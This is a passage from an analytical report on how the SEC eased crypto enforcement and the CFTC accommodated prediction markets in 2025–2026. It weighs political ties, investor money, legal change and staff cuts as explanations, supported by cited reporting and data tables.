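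Some SEC staff apparently expected the agency to retreat from crypto enforcement. Protess, Fuller and colleagues (2025) reported in *The S.E.C. Was Tough on Crypto*, a *New York Times* investigation, that one senior member of the crypto unit took an unannounced holiday of several weeks after the 2024 election. Another refused to sign one of the few crypto cases the agency still brought. The SEC filed more than half of its 2024 crypto actions in September and October, and only four in November and December. Gensler was still chairman, so enforcement slowed before the new leaders had made any decisions.

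Uyeda became acting chairman in January 2025 and set up a task force to write crypto policy. In February the SEC replaced its crypto unit with one that had fewer lawyers working on crypto, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update*. Jorge Tenreiro, the head of litigation, had overseen most of the crypto cases, and Uyeda moved him to the IT department. The agency then began closing investigations, and by December at least ten firms had announced that they were no longer under scrutiny.

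The SEC first offered to pause its lawsuit against Coinbase. Coinbase refused, so the agency offered to drop the case but keep the right to bring it back under different leaders. Coinbase refused again. Its chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, told the *Times* that "either they would surrender or we would keep litigating". The SEC then dismissed the case permanently. A company with little money might have had to accept the pause, so Coinbase's wealth probably improved its terms. But the SEC officials it was negotiating with had objected to this kind of case for years, and Coinbase would have had a much harder time with Gensler.

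Lawyers for other firms asked for similar deals, and by the end of May the SEC had dropped six more cases, including those against Binance, the exchange Kraken, the software company Consensys and the trading firm Cumberland. It also asked judges to pause four cases while it sought settlements, including one against the exchange Gemini and a fraud case against the entrepreneur Justin Sun and his Tron Foundation.

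Gemini ran a programme that let customers earn interest by lending their crypto to a firm called Genesis. In late 2022 Genesis froze the accounts of 230,000 people, and one 73-year-old woman pleaded with Gemini to return her life savings of $199,000. The SEC sued both companies for selling an unregistered product, a suit that Gemini's co-founder Tyler Winklevoss called a "manufactured parking ticket". Customers got their money back after Genesis settled with New York State, and the SEC dropped its case against Gemini in January 2026.

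The retreat was harder once a court had issued its judgment, because regulators need a judge's agreement to undo a final order, even when the company wants the same thing. In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay $125 million, and in 2025 the SEC asked her to accept $50 million instead. She refused, and Ripple paid in full. Gemini had agreed to pay the CFTC a $5 million penalty just before Trump took office. *Federal Judge Rejects Gemini And CFTC Joint Bid To Vacate $5 Million* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the agency and the company jointly asked a New York judge, Alvin Hellerstein, to cancel the order, and he declined.

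### How far enforcement fell

Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* reports that the SEC brought 13 new crypto actions in 2025, down from 33 in 2024, and dismissed seven cases. The SEC filed five of the 13 in January, before Gary Gensler left as chair. Penalties totaled $142 million, less than 3% of the 2024 figure.

The total penalties make the fall look bigger than it was, because Terraform accounted for $4.55 billion of the $4.98 billion in 2024. Without Terraform, penalties fell by about two-thirds from about $430 million. The median penalty fell much further, from $1.65 million in January 2025 to $85,000 in the rest of the year, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about corporate liability.

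Cornerstone also counted 101 SEC lawyers who led crypto investigations in 2023, and 33 in 2025. The drop is weak evidence that the agency ran short of staff, because Cornerstone takes the names from the press releases that announce cases. When the SEC brings fewer cases, fewer lawyers appear in the count, even if nobody has left. The number of lawyers per case rose slightly, from about two in 2023 to about two and a half in 2025.

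### What the *Times* found

Protess and colleagues analysed thousands of court records and interviewed dozens of people to find out what happened to the crypto cases open when Trump returned to office. They found 23, of which 21 dated from the Biden years and two from Trump's first term. The SEC eased 14 of them: it dismissed seven, and in the other seven it asked for a freeze, proposed a favourable settlement or conceded.

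The journalists found that in 2025 the SEC dismissed 33% of the crypto cases it had inherited from the Biden years and 4% of its cases against everyone else. The agency does not normally drop cases like this when the president changes. Under Biden it did not voluntarily dismiss any crypto case left over from Trump's first term, apart from claims against a defendant who had died and part of a case that a judge had ruled against.

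Eight of the 14 cases that the SEC eased were against defendants with business or political ties to Trump or his family. None of the nine cases it did not ease involved a defendant with known ties. If the eight cases with ties were spread randomly among the 23, the probability that all eight would be among the 14 eased cases would be about 0.6%, so luck is a poor explanation.

Favouritism is still only one possible explanation. The nine remaining defendants were little known, while Binance, Coinbase, Kraken and Ripple were among the biggest names in crypto. Big companies are more likely to donate to a president, but they also have better lawyers, more customers and richer backers. The *Times* recorded ties but not how much each firm had raised, so its figures can't separate the effect of political connections from that of wealth. Some ties also came too late to have influenced the outcome.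 Cumberland's parent company, for example, invested nearly $100 million in the president's media company about two months after the SEC dropped the case, and says it received the offer only after the case ended. Six of the eased cases involved defendants with no known ties.

Protess and colleagues found no indication that Trump had pressed the SEC to go easy on particular firms, and no evidence that the firms had tried to influence their cases through donations or business deals. Okoth (2025) reported in *Coinbase CLO Paul Grewal* that Grewal called their article's headline misleading because the story itself admitted that it had found nothing improper. Grewal is right about what the journalists found, but the SEC's negotiations are mostly private, and a company that hoped for better treatment would not have needed to ask for it in writing.

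The *Times* reported that the SEC had brought no crypto cases, "as defined by The Times", since Trump's return, which seems to contradict Cornerstone's count of eight, all alleging fraud. The most likely explanation is that the newspaper left out frauds in which crypto was used mainly to attract victims. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Fraud Enforcers Keep Pace Under Trump Despite Crypto Retreat* describes two suits against individual executives who allegedly used crypto ventures to raise tens of millions of dollars. It also covers a case against Unicoin, whose chief executive considers the case a holdover from the previous administration. Timing accounts for some of the difference too, because the *Times* article appeared before the SEC charged three purported crypto trading platforms in December 2025, as described in White & Case's *SEC FY 2025 Review*.

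The two counts are consistent if the SEC stopped suing crypto businesses for operating without registration but kept suing people for stealing. Atkins took this position in a November 2025 speech, arguing that many tokens are not securities but that "fraud remains fraud".

### The SEC's reasons, and the replies

The SEC mainly argues that it had no authority to bring many of the cases. Peirce told the *Times* that her predecessors had sued "without a legal basis". Uyeda said it was inappropriate to continue with lawsuits if the agency might soon disavow the theories behind them. Both had dissented for years, so their positions are sincere, but they are stronger as predictions than as descriptions of the law in early 2025. Torres had ruled partly for the SEC and Failla mostly for it. The agency gave up a possible appeals court ruling when it dropped the Coinbase case.

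The agency also objects to what Atkins calls "regulation by enforcement", which means suing firms to establish what the rules are. It believes it should write rules for crypto before enforcing them. Gensler took the opposite position. He said in 2022 that existing laws "don't just go away" when a new technology comes along, and most of the tokens' buyers would have had no protection while the agency worked on new rules.

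In its fiscal 2025 results, the SEC said that seven crypto registration cases, six cases about the definition of a securities dealer and 95 cases against financial firms that had failed to keep staff messages had "identified no direct investor harm" and brought investors no benefit. It blamed its previous leaders for misreading the law, wasting resources and putting the number of cases ahead of investor protection, and said the new commission had moved resources to fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust. Sidley, a law firm, quotes the agency as calling the crypto dismissals a "necessary course correction".

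The SEC included the 95 message cases, which is a point in its favour because it was criticising its own record on established financial firms by the same standard. The claim about harm is weaker. Registration is meant to make firms disclose risks and accept supervision before customers lose money, so a lack of losses does not show that a breach was harmless. Gemini's customers were locked out of their accounts for more than a year in what was legally a registration dispute. CryptoSlate's *SEC reverses course on crypto enforcement and disowns its own playbook* identifies the seven registration cases as the seven that the SEC dismissed. If that is right, the list includes the case against Binance, which also alleged fraud. The cases against Binance and Justin Sun's Tron fit the SEC's explanation worst, and both companies had ties to the president.

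The SEC denies favouritism. It told the *Times* that politics "had nothing to do with" its decisions and that its Republican commissioners had opposed most crypto cases long before Trump began supporting the industry. The voting record supports the claim about the commissioners.

Several people who worked on the cases were unconvinced. Christopher Martin, who led one of the dismissed lawsuits and then retired, called the retreat "a complete surrender" and said the agency had "thrown investors to the wolves". Victor Suthammanont, a former enforcement lawyer who had been through two earlier changes of administration, said he had never seen anything like this one. Caroline Crenshaw, the last Democratic commissioner, thought crypto firms could now "effectively get away with anything". Martin and Crenshaw had reasons to defend their own side, as Peirce and Uyeda did, but Suthammanont's comparison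 is useful because earlier administrations had also disagreed with their predecessors.

### The record in 2026

In March 2026 Margaret Ryan, the SEC's head of enforcement, resigned after about six months. Three people familiar with the matter told Prentice and Taylor of Reuters that she had clashed with the agency's leaders, partly over cases with ties to Trump and his family. Two of them said she had wanted to pursue fraud more aggressively. Ryan declined to comment and gave no reason in her resignation email.

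One of the disputed cases was reportedly Sun's. It ended that month in a $10 million settlement, according to *Former SEC enforcement chief quit after disputes over Trump-linked cases*, an article on the website of the crypto exchange BingX. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Atkins of letting people with money or connections "act with impunity". Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for the agency's records on its crypto cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senators Query SEC on Crypto After Enforcement Head Quits* (2026). The Reuters account is the strongest evidence so far that ties to the president affected particular cases, though it rests on anonymous sources.

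Crypto firms have also done well in other disputes. In July the SEC agreed to pay Coinbase $150,000 to settle a lawsuit over access to the agency's records (Volkova, *SEC settles Coinbase FOIA suit over crypto records*, 2026). A week later a judge dismissed much of a suit by customers who accused the exchange of selling tokens illegally (Claims Journal, *Coinbase Beats Much of Customer Lawsuit Over US Token Sales*, 2026). Private lawsuits can partly replace a regulator's case, but this one has so far given customers much less than they asked for.

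By late 2026 the SEC was also bringing far fewer cases outside crypto. It brought 30% fewer actions against public companies in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, and NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* found that the agency had filed 93% of the fiscal 2025 actions before the change of administration. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reported a further fall of 71% in fiscal 2026. Money from crypto investors can hardly explain this broader decline, but it remains a possible reason why the SEC dropped so many existing crypto cases while keeping nearly all of its existing cases outside crypto.

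## What did the CFTC do about prediction markets as investors moved in?

The CFTC reversed itself on prediction markets more completely than the SEC did on crypto. In 2024 it was in court trying to stop the exchange Kalshi from taking bets on elections, but by 2026 it was suing states that wanted to stop Kalshi from taking bets on football. Crypto firms had rich backers for years before the SEC retreated, whereas most of the billions now invested in prediction markets came after the CFTC had begun to relent.

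### A bet at 62 cents

Suppose an exchange lists an event contract that pays $1 if Kansas City wins on Sunday and nothing if it loses. One trader pays 62 cents for the "yes" side, and another pays 38 cents for "no". The exchange holds the full dollar and pays it to whichever trader is right, so the first trader will either gain 38 cents or lose 62. The price is also a rough forecast, because (ignoring fees) "yes" is a good buy only for someone who thinks the chance of a win is above 62%. Traders can also sell before the game ends. If Kansas City scores first and the price rises to 80 cents, the first trader can sell for a profit of 18 cents.

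A bookmaker takes the other side of its customers' bets. A prediction market mostly matches customers with one another and charges a fee, although Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades itself, as Vladeck (2026) points out in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Someone betting on a game may not notice the difference. Sports typically account for 80% or more of the platforms' weekly trading, according to Michigan Public's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, so most of the business depends on whether the law treats a sports contract as a financial product or as a bet.

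### Why a commodities regulator is in charge

The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over US futures exchanges, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act extended its authority to swaps. A typical swap is a deal between two firms to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a floating one, but Congress defined the term much more broadly to include contracts that pay out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A hurricane clearly fits that description, but courts disagree about whether a football game does.

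A company needs a CFTC licence to run a prediction market exchange. Once it has one, it can add new products by certifying that they comply with the law, and start trading them soon afterwards without waiting for approval. A product therefore goes ahead unless the agency objects.

Congress gave the CFTC the power to ban contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026), the agency adopted a regulation in 2011 that banned everything on the list outright but did not define "gaming". The report adds that in 2024, under President Biden's chairman Rostin Behnam, the agency proposed a definition that would have ruled out contracts on both sports and elections. So the CFTC had a rule it could have used to stop sports contracts, although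 the platforms would surely have fought over what it meant.

### Three platforms

PredictIt was the smallest of the three and never attracted much private capital. It opened in 2014 as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, after CFTC staff sent a no-action letter, which is a promise not to recommend a case if the recipient meets certain conditions. Each contract was limited to 5,000 traders, who could put in at most $850 each. In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, saying that the university had broken its terms, and gave PredictIt six months to close. Some of its traders and academic users sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the withdrawal was probably unlawful because the agency had not properly explained it, and PredictIt stayed open.

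Polymarket, which Shayne Coplan founded in 2020, takes bets in cryptocurrency. In January 2022 the CFTC fined it $1.4 million for running an unregistered market and ordered it to wind down the contracts that broke the rules. Polymarket agreed to keep Americans out and continued operating offshore. A week after the 2024 election, FBI agents searched Coplan's home in an inquiry into whether Americans were still trading there. The Justice Department and the CFTC closed their investigations in July 2025 without bringing charges. That month Polymarket paid $112 million for a small exchange that the CFTC had recently licensed, which gave it a legal way back into the United States.

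The CFTC licensed Kalshi in 2020, before the exchange opened. When Kalshi tried to list contracts on which party would control Congress, the CFTC blocked them in September 2023 on the grounds that they involved gaming and activity illegal under many states' laws. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor illegal activity. An appeals court then refused to keep the contracts off the market while the CFTC appealed, so Americans could legally bet on the presidential election through a licensed exchange. The agency dropped its appeal in May 2025.

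During that case, Kalshi's lawyers had argued that "gaming" meant betting on games such as football, not elections. In January 2025, days after Donald Trump's inauguration, Kalshi began to list contracts on sports. Behnam's CFTC had just opened a review of similar contracts from a rival, Crypto.com, but the agency's new leaders never followed it with a ban, and they left Kalshi's contracts alone too. This was a clear case of forbearance, since the contracts could continue without a formal decision.

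The table puts the main funding rounds beside the regulators' decisions.

| Date | Investors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2022 | | CFTC fines Polymarket $1.4 million |
| Aug 2022 | | CFTC staff withdraw PredictIt's permission |
| Sep 2023 | | CFTC blocks Kalshi's election contracts |
| Sep 2024 | | Kalshi beats the CFTC in court |
| May 2025 | | CFTC drops its appeal |
| Jun 2025 | Kalshi raises $185 million at a $2 billion valuation | |
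| Jul 2025 | | Federal probes of Polymarket close; CFTC staff loosen PredictIt's limits |
| Aug 2025 | 1789 Capital, partly owned by Donald Trump Jr., invests in Polymarket | |
| Sep 2025 | | CFTC staff excuse Polymarket's new exchange from some reporting rules; PredictIt's operator gets a full licence |
| Oct 2025 | Intercontinental Exchange, owner of the New York Stock Exchange, agrees to put up to $2 billion into Polymarket at about $8 billion; Kalshi reaches $5 billion | |
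| Nov 2025 | | CFTC lets Polymarket take American customers through brokers |
| Dec 2025 | Kalshi reaches $11 billion | |
| Feb 2026 | | CFTC withdraws the 2024 proposal and files its first brief against a state |
| Apr 2026 | | CFTC starts suing states |
| May 2026 | Kalshi reaches $22 billion | |
| Oct 2026 | Kalshi reaches $40 billion | CFTC sues Utah; Utah charges Kalshi with crimes |

Most of the big rounds followed a favourable decision. Kalshi's $2 billion valuation came a month after the CFTC dropped its appeal, and Intercontinental Exchange invested in Polymarket after the federal probes closed and the CFTC's staff sent their letter. This timing suggests investors were responding to a friendlier regulator, at least in 2025. These investments can't have caused the decisions that came before them, although officials may have expected the money.

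PredictIt had hardly any investors, but it benefited from the change at the CFTC in 2025 in the same months as two well-funded platforms. CFTC staff raised its limit per trader from $850 to $3,500 and removed the cap on the number of traders, and its operator then got a full exchange licence.

The CFTC's lawsuits against states are harder to separate from private investment, because by April 2026 investors had billions at stake in the platforms. *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026) lists Wellington, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Morgan Stanley's investment arm and several trading firms among the backers in the October round. Kalshi's valuation nearly doubled between May and October, even though two federal appeals courts ruled against the company in that time. Polymarket was seeking funding at a valuation of about $21 billion, according to 董's Chinese-language report,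 *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资，最新估值400亿美元*.

### Fewer people, and far fewer cases

The CFTC was short of staff long before investors moved into prediction markets. Timothy Massad, who ran it under Barack Obama, said in Bloomberg Government's *CFTC's Ex-Leaders Doubt It Can Juggle Crypto, Prediction Markets* (2026) that even then it lacked the resources for all its duties. Its staff fell by about a quarter in eighteen months, from 726 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 631 a year later and 551 in March 2026.

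Enforcement fell much further than staffing. The agency brought 58 enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 and 11 in the twelve months after the change of administration. Three lawyers counted the cases for Reuters, and Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted their figures in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). If cases had fallen only in proportion to staff, the CFTC would have brought about 44. The money it obtained also fell, from $17.1 billion to less than $1 billion, but $12.7 billion of the earlier total came from one order against the collapsed exchange FTX.

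Leadership explains part of the gap. Caroline Pham, the acting chair for most of 2025, told staff to focus again on fraud and manipulation. By May they had disposed of half of the agency's open matters, several hundred in all, according to Paul Weiss. Many of those concerned record-keeping or reporting. In April she also told staff not to bring a registration case over digital assets unless the defendant had known about the requirement and broken it on purpose. Joe Konizeski, who spent 26 years as a CFTC enforcement lawyer before the agency forced him out, told NPR in *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) that Pham had simply announced the closure of all crypto cases. He has reason to resent Pham, but another former CFTC lawyer, speaking anonymously, described the same change to NPR.

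The staff shortage did end some cases that had nothing to do with crypto or prediction markets. Konizeski blames it for the dismissal of a foreign exchange fraud case against WorldWideMarkets, which was accused of taking millions from its customers. But the agency still licensed 12 new exchanges between January 2025 and August 2026 and started a long series of lawsuits against states. The staff cuts are also partly a policy choice. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, said that "one way to deregulate is simply not have the staff" to enforce the rules.

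The CFTC told NPR that it expects to hire about 100 people by the end of 2026, and that some of its staff, like staff at many agencies, had chosen to leave public service. The Trump administration has asked Congress for enough money to employ 650 people. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, planned to open an inquiry into the cuts in December 2026.

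### The officials who objected

In May 2026 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Sharon LaFraniere and David Yaffe-Bellany, based on agency records and interviews with more than 30 people. The Block's *NYT investigation alleges CFTC purged staff who questioned Trump-tied crypto firms* (2026) covers most of its findings. The investigation concerns three companies that needed the CFTC's approval for their prediction markets. Senior career officials thought that Polymarket had too few protections against fraud, that Crypto.com might be treating small bettors unfairly, and that Gemini Titan, an affiliate of the exchange Gemini, had not finished the review it needed before opening.

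Pham and a senior adviser, Brigitte Weyls, intervened on behalf of all three. While staff were still reviewing Gemini Titan's application, Weyls reportedly sent them a draft memo recommending approval, though staff normally write such recommendations for the commissioners. By Christmas, two officials who had raised concerns were on leave, barred from the office and under internal investigation. The agency did the same to three others who had worked on crypto enforcement, and told none of the five what they had done wrong. Colleagues concluded that they should not "cause trouble for those industries".

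Pham left in December 2025 for MoonPay, a crypto company that partners with Polymarket. Weyls became general counsel of Gemini Titan in March. These moves fit Laffont and Tirole's model, in which regulators help a firm in the hope of a job, but they don't show that either woman had an offer in mind when she helped. Neither responded to the *Times*. Polymarket and Crypto.com said they had strong safeguards and obeyed the rules, and the White House denied any conflict of interest.

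All three companies had business ties to the president's family. Kalshi, the most valuable platform, was not one of the three, though Donald Trump Jr. advises it too. So the investigation is better evidence that connections helped than that large private investment did.

Brian Quintenz, Trump's first choice to chair the CFTC, published private messages in which Gemini's co-founder Tyler Winklevoss pressed him to prioritize the company's complaint about the agency's enforcement lawyers. Winklevoss offered to raise the matter with the president. Quintenz made no promise, the Winklevoss brothers lobbied against him, and the White House withdrew his nomination. Michael Selig got the job instead and later asked Judge Hellerstein to cancel Gemini's $5 million penalty, which the judge refused to do. These messages come closer than anything in the SEC's record to the proof Carpenter and Moss want,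 that an industry acted on purpose to change policy. But they concern one company's grievance, and Selig may have agreed with it anyway.

### The chairman's defence

Selig, who represented crypto firms as a law firm partner, argues that event contracts have been part of the CFTC's system for more than two decades and that unclear rules have held them back. In an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Futures markets and crypto high on agenda of agency's new leader*, he complained of past "political motivation to target market participants" in some industries. He wants the agency to publish formal rules and rely less on staff decisions, which outsiders can't see and a new administration can easily undo.

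PredictIt's history supports him on that last point, since staff gave it permission and then took it away with little explanation. Selig has also followed the open procedure he recommends. The CFTC put about 40 questions to the public and got more than 3,500 comments, then proposed a rule in the summer of 2026 and got nearly 1,400 more. The proposal would place some limits on the platforms. It defines gaming to include sports, so a contract on a player's touchdowns would count, and the agency could ban such a contract after weighing risks such as manipulation. But the exchange could keep the contract trading during a review of up to 90 days, even if the CFTC asked it to stop.

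His argument is weaker as an explanation of what happened in 2025. The proposal he withdrew in February 2026 had also gone through public comment, and it would have settled the uncertainty by banning sports contracts. A preference for written rules also doesn't explain why the agency suspended people who asked questions. And because he is the only commissioner, outsiders have no dissents to read like the ones Peirce and Uyeda wrote at the SEC.

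### Charging traders, suing states

The CFTC still polices the people who trade on these markets. In February 2026 its enforcement staff published an advisory about two cases that Kalshi had handled on its own. An editor for a YouTube channel had bet on how the channel's videos would perform, and Kalshi took back about $5,400 in profits, fined the editor $15,000 and imposed a two-year suspension. A candidate for governor of California had bet on his own race, and Kalshi fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. In the advisory, staff reminded traders that the CFTC could have charged both. In March the agency's new head of enforcement, David Miller, made insider trading one of his five priorities and called it a "myth" that the law doesn't cover prediction markets.

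In April, federal prosecutors and the CFTC charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who allegedly helped plan the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors accuse him of using classified information about the operation to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket. As of late May, this was the CFTC's only prediction-market case of Trump's second term, according to the *Times*.

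These cases are worth bringing because insiders cheat other traders. They also help the platforms, which lose customers if people think the market is rigged. According to K&L Gates, the agency sees exchanges as the first line of defence and thinks they should watch their own traders, which leaves open who checks the exchanges.

The CFTC has sided with the platforms against the states. On 2 April 2026 it and the Justice Department sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois for trying to apply their gambling laws to event contracts. By the end of October it had sued, or tried to join lawsuits against, at least eleven states. In July a Michigan court ordered Kalshi to cancel some trades by people in the state, and the CFTC used its emergency powers to tell Kalshi to honour them. Kalshi had reportedly already obeyed the court.

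The CFTC's sharpest dispute was with Utah, which it sued in late October to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Tupikova (2026) noted in *Kalshi Series G Led by Wellington and Sequoia Values It at $40bn* that Kalshi announced its $40 billion valuation the same week.

Federal and Utah officials treated Kalshi in opposite ways even though its investors and funding were the same, so the size of its funding can't be enough to make a regulator hold back. Party loyalty can't explain the difference by itself either, because Utah, Ohio and Tennessee all have Republican governments and all fought Kalshi. States that license and tax sportsbooks have their own reason to oppose it, because a rival that pays no gambling tax threatens that income.

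### The Polymarket investigation

A new investigation of Polymarket is the best evidence that the CFTC does not simply protect the platforms. PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026) reported in July that the investigation covers marketing, consumer protection and compliance, and is much broader than the 2022 case about registration. In late June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had urged Selig to look into claims that Polymarket promoted its offshore site with simulated trading pages, staged transactions and influencers whose payments it did not disclose.

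The CFTC opened an inquiry into Polymarket even though the company had billions from investors and a presidential son among its advisers. The inquiry's subject also fits Selig's promise to pursue deception while leaving the legality of the product to rules. The timing makes the inquiry harder to interpret, because it became public about a month after the *Times* article, when Congress and the press were both watching. It may be an example of Culpepper's finding that business loses influence once the public pays attention. An investigation is also an early and reversible step, and the agency closed its last one into Polymarket without charges. In April, Representative Jim McGovern had asked Selig at a hearing whether the White House ever wanted a Polymarket investigation dropped, according to Axios' *Prediction markets regulator vows to investigate insider trading* (2026).

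### The states' case reaches the Supreme Court

Much now depends on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Kalshi says it runs a national financial exchange that "cannot be regulated by 50 different regulators". New Jersey replies that Congress never meant a commodities law to put the CFTC in charge of sports gambling.

In April 2026 a divided Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, sided with Kalshi, deciding that sports contracts on a licensed exchange are probably swaps and that federal law probably overrides the state's gambling laws. This was a preliminary ruling, so Kalshi only had to show a reasonable chance of winning. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in late August, in a case from Nevada. In September the Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi in Ohio and Tennessee, finding that the company's sports contracts are not swaps (*KalshiEX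 LLC v. Schuler*, 2026). The Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Maryland in November (Raymond, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, Reuters, 2026).

Three appeals courts have now sided with the states and one with Kalshi. Tupikova (2026), in *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*, explains that the company took some comfort from the Maryland case because the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Kalshi has also asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the CFTC's recent rule proposals "substantially undermine" the September decision (Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*).

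On 2 September, New Jersey asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. The docket for *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026) lists briefs from Ohio with 38 other states and the District of Columbia, from 145 Native American tribes and tribal organisations, from casino groups, and from Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC and later the SEC. Kalshi has twice obtained extensions, and its response is due on 7 December. If the justices accept the case by about mid-January, they could decide it by the summer of 2027.

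Casinos and sportsbooks are the organised rivals that Stigler and Becker would expect to demand enforcement. FanDuel and DraftKings, the largest online sportsbooks, operate under state licences and taxes that prediction markets avoid, and have been among those markets' main opponents. But both hedged in December 2025 by launching prediction markets of their own, FanDuel with CME Group, the biggest US futures exchange. A company that sells both products has less reason to want the rules enforced against one of them. The states can't hedge in this way, and if the Supreme Court sides with them, the CFTC's forbearance will protect the platforms much less, because any state could bring the cases that the CFTC won't.

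## Was it the money, the election, the law or the staff?

Four things could explain why the SEC and the CFTC went easier on well-funded firms in 2025. Private capital may have protected the firms, the 2024 election may have brought in officials who disliked the cases, the law may have changed, or the agencies may have lost too many staff. The crypto record is long enough to test these explanations against one another, and the shorter prediction-market record helps in a few places.

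### Funding and cases, year by year

If large sums of private capital made regulators hold back, enforcement should have weakened as the money came in. *Crypto VC Trends* (Riccio, 2025) totals the investment using data from the research company PitchBook, and *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital* gives totals from Galaxy, a crypto investment firm. Their totals for 2024 differ by $0.8 billion, so it is safer to compare years only within a column.

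| Year | Funding in $ billion, Riccio | Funding in $ billion, Galaxy | New SEC crypto cases, Cornerstone Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.4 | | 18 |
| 2019 | 3.3 | | 19 |
| 2020 | 4.2 | | 29 |
| 2021 | 24.3 | | 20 |
| 2022 | 30.3 | | 30 |
| 2023 | 9.8 | | 47 |
| 2024 | 10.7 | 11.5 | 33 |
| 2025 | 6.8 (to June) | 20 | 13 |
| 2026 | | 14.5 (to September) | no total yet |

The 2026 funding figure comes from *Crypto Venture Investment Fell 20% to $4.5 Billion in the Third Quarter* (2026), which reports Galaxy's data.

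Funding grew nearly sixfold in 2021 and peaked in 2022, yet the SEC brought its most cases in 2023. For 2018 to 2024, the correlation between a year's funding and the same year's cases is 0.04 (1 means the two always rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated). The correlation between each year's cases and the previous year's funding is 0.70, which fits the time cases take to prepare. But the calculation uses only seven pairs of numbers, and the correlation falls to 0.29 without the pair for 2022 funding and 2023 cases. FTX collapsed between that funding and those cases, as Rowe (2024) noted when reporting the 2023 record.

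Companies may still have been safer from enforcement during the boom because the SEC couldn't keep up. In 2020 it brought 2.7 crypto cases for every 100 venture deals in PitchBook's data. The rate dropped to 0.7 in 2021 and recovered to 2.4 only in 2023, after the number of deals had fallen by 44%. The comparison is rough, since many of the people the SEC sued for crypto fraud had never raised venture money.

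The link with changes of administration is clearer. Cases fell by 31% in 2021, when Gensler took over, and by 60% in 2025. If 2021 is typical, the arrival of new leaders explains about half of the 2025 fall, and something else explains the rest.

The leniency could also have attracted the money. By Galaxy's count, funding rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $20 billion in 2025, but $3 billion of that went to Revolut, a British digital bank that also sells crypto, and $2 billion was MGX's investment in Binance. Without those two deals, funding rose by 30%. Investors didn't rush in when the SEC dropped its cases. Riccio found that funding fell by 55% in the second quarter of 2025, even leaving out the Binance deal, and that there were fewer deals than in any quarter since 2020. One investor told Khatri (2026), in *The Funding*, that the earlier boom came from zero interest rates, "retail mania"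 and big institutions' fear of missing out.

Galaxy also found that US-based companies received most crypto venture money even under a regulatory regime it calls "often hostile". This is evidence against the structural power explanation, although some officials may still have feared that strict enforcement would drive investors away.

### The cases the SEC inherited

The 23 crypto cases open in January 2025 allow a closer test. Protess and colleagues found ties to Trump or his family in eight of them, and the SEC eased all eight. The table adds the SEC's allegations, mostly from CoinDesk's *Where All the SEC Cases Are*, and where each company's money came from.

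| Defendant | Main allegations | Private capital | Tie to the president | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Registration | Venture-backed; worth about $86 billion at its 2021 listing | Donation to the inauguration | Dropped |
| Consensys | Registration | $450 million round in 2022 | Donation to the inauguration | Dropped |
| Kraken | Registration; mixing customers' money with its own | Little until an $800 million round in late 2025 | Donation to the inauguration | Dropped |
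| Cumberland | Registration | Owned by the trading firm DRW | DRW invested in the president's media company after the case | Dropped |
| Binance | Registration; fraud | Little until MGX's $2 billion in 2025 | Deal that used the Trump family's digital currency | Dropped |
| Ripple | Registration | $200 million in 2019; $500 million in late 2025 | Nearly $5 million for the inauguration | SEC sought a smaller penalty; judge refused |
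| Gemini | Registration | $400 million in 2021, at a $7.1 billion valuation | Founders' donations and a stake in a Trump son's company | Paused, then dropped |
| Tron | Fraud; market manipulation; registration | Token sale in 2017 | Founder bought $75 million of the family's tokens | Paused, then settled for $10 million |

Six of the eight were registration cases without a fraud claim, so the SEC's stated preference for fraud cases explains most of the list. These defendants were also large companies, because an unlicensed exchange becomes a priority for the SEC only once it has many customers. Most small firms accused of failing to register had left the docket by January 2025. Cornerstone Research notes that a number of the cases against small token issuers settled in administrative proceedings, under both Clayton and Gensler. The registration cases still in court were largely against defendants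 who could afford to keep fighting, which makes it very hard to separate the type of charge from the defendant's wealth.

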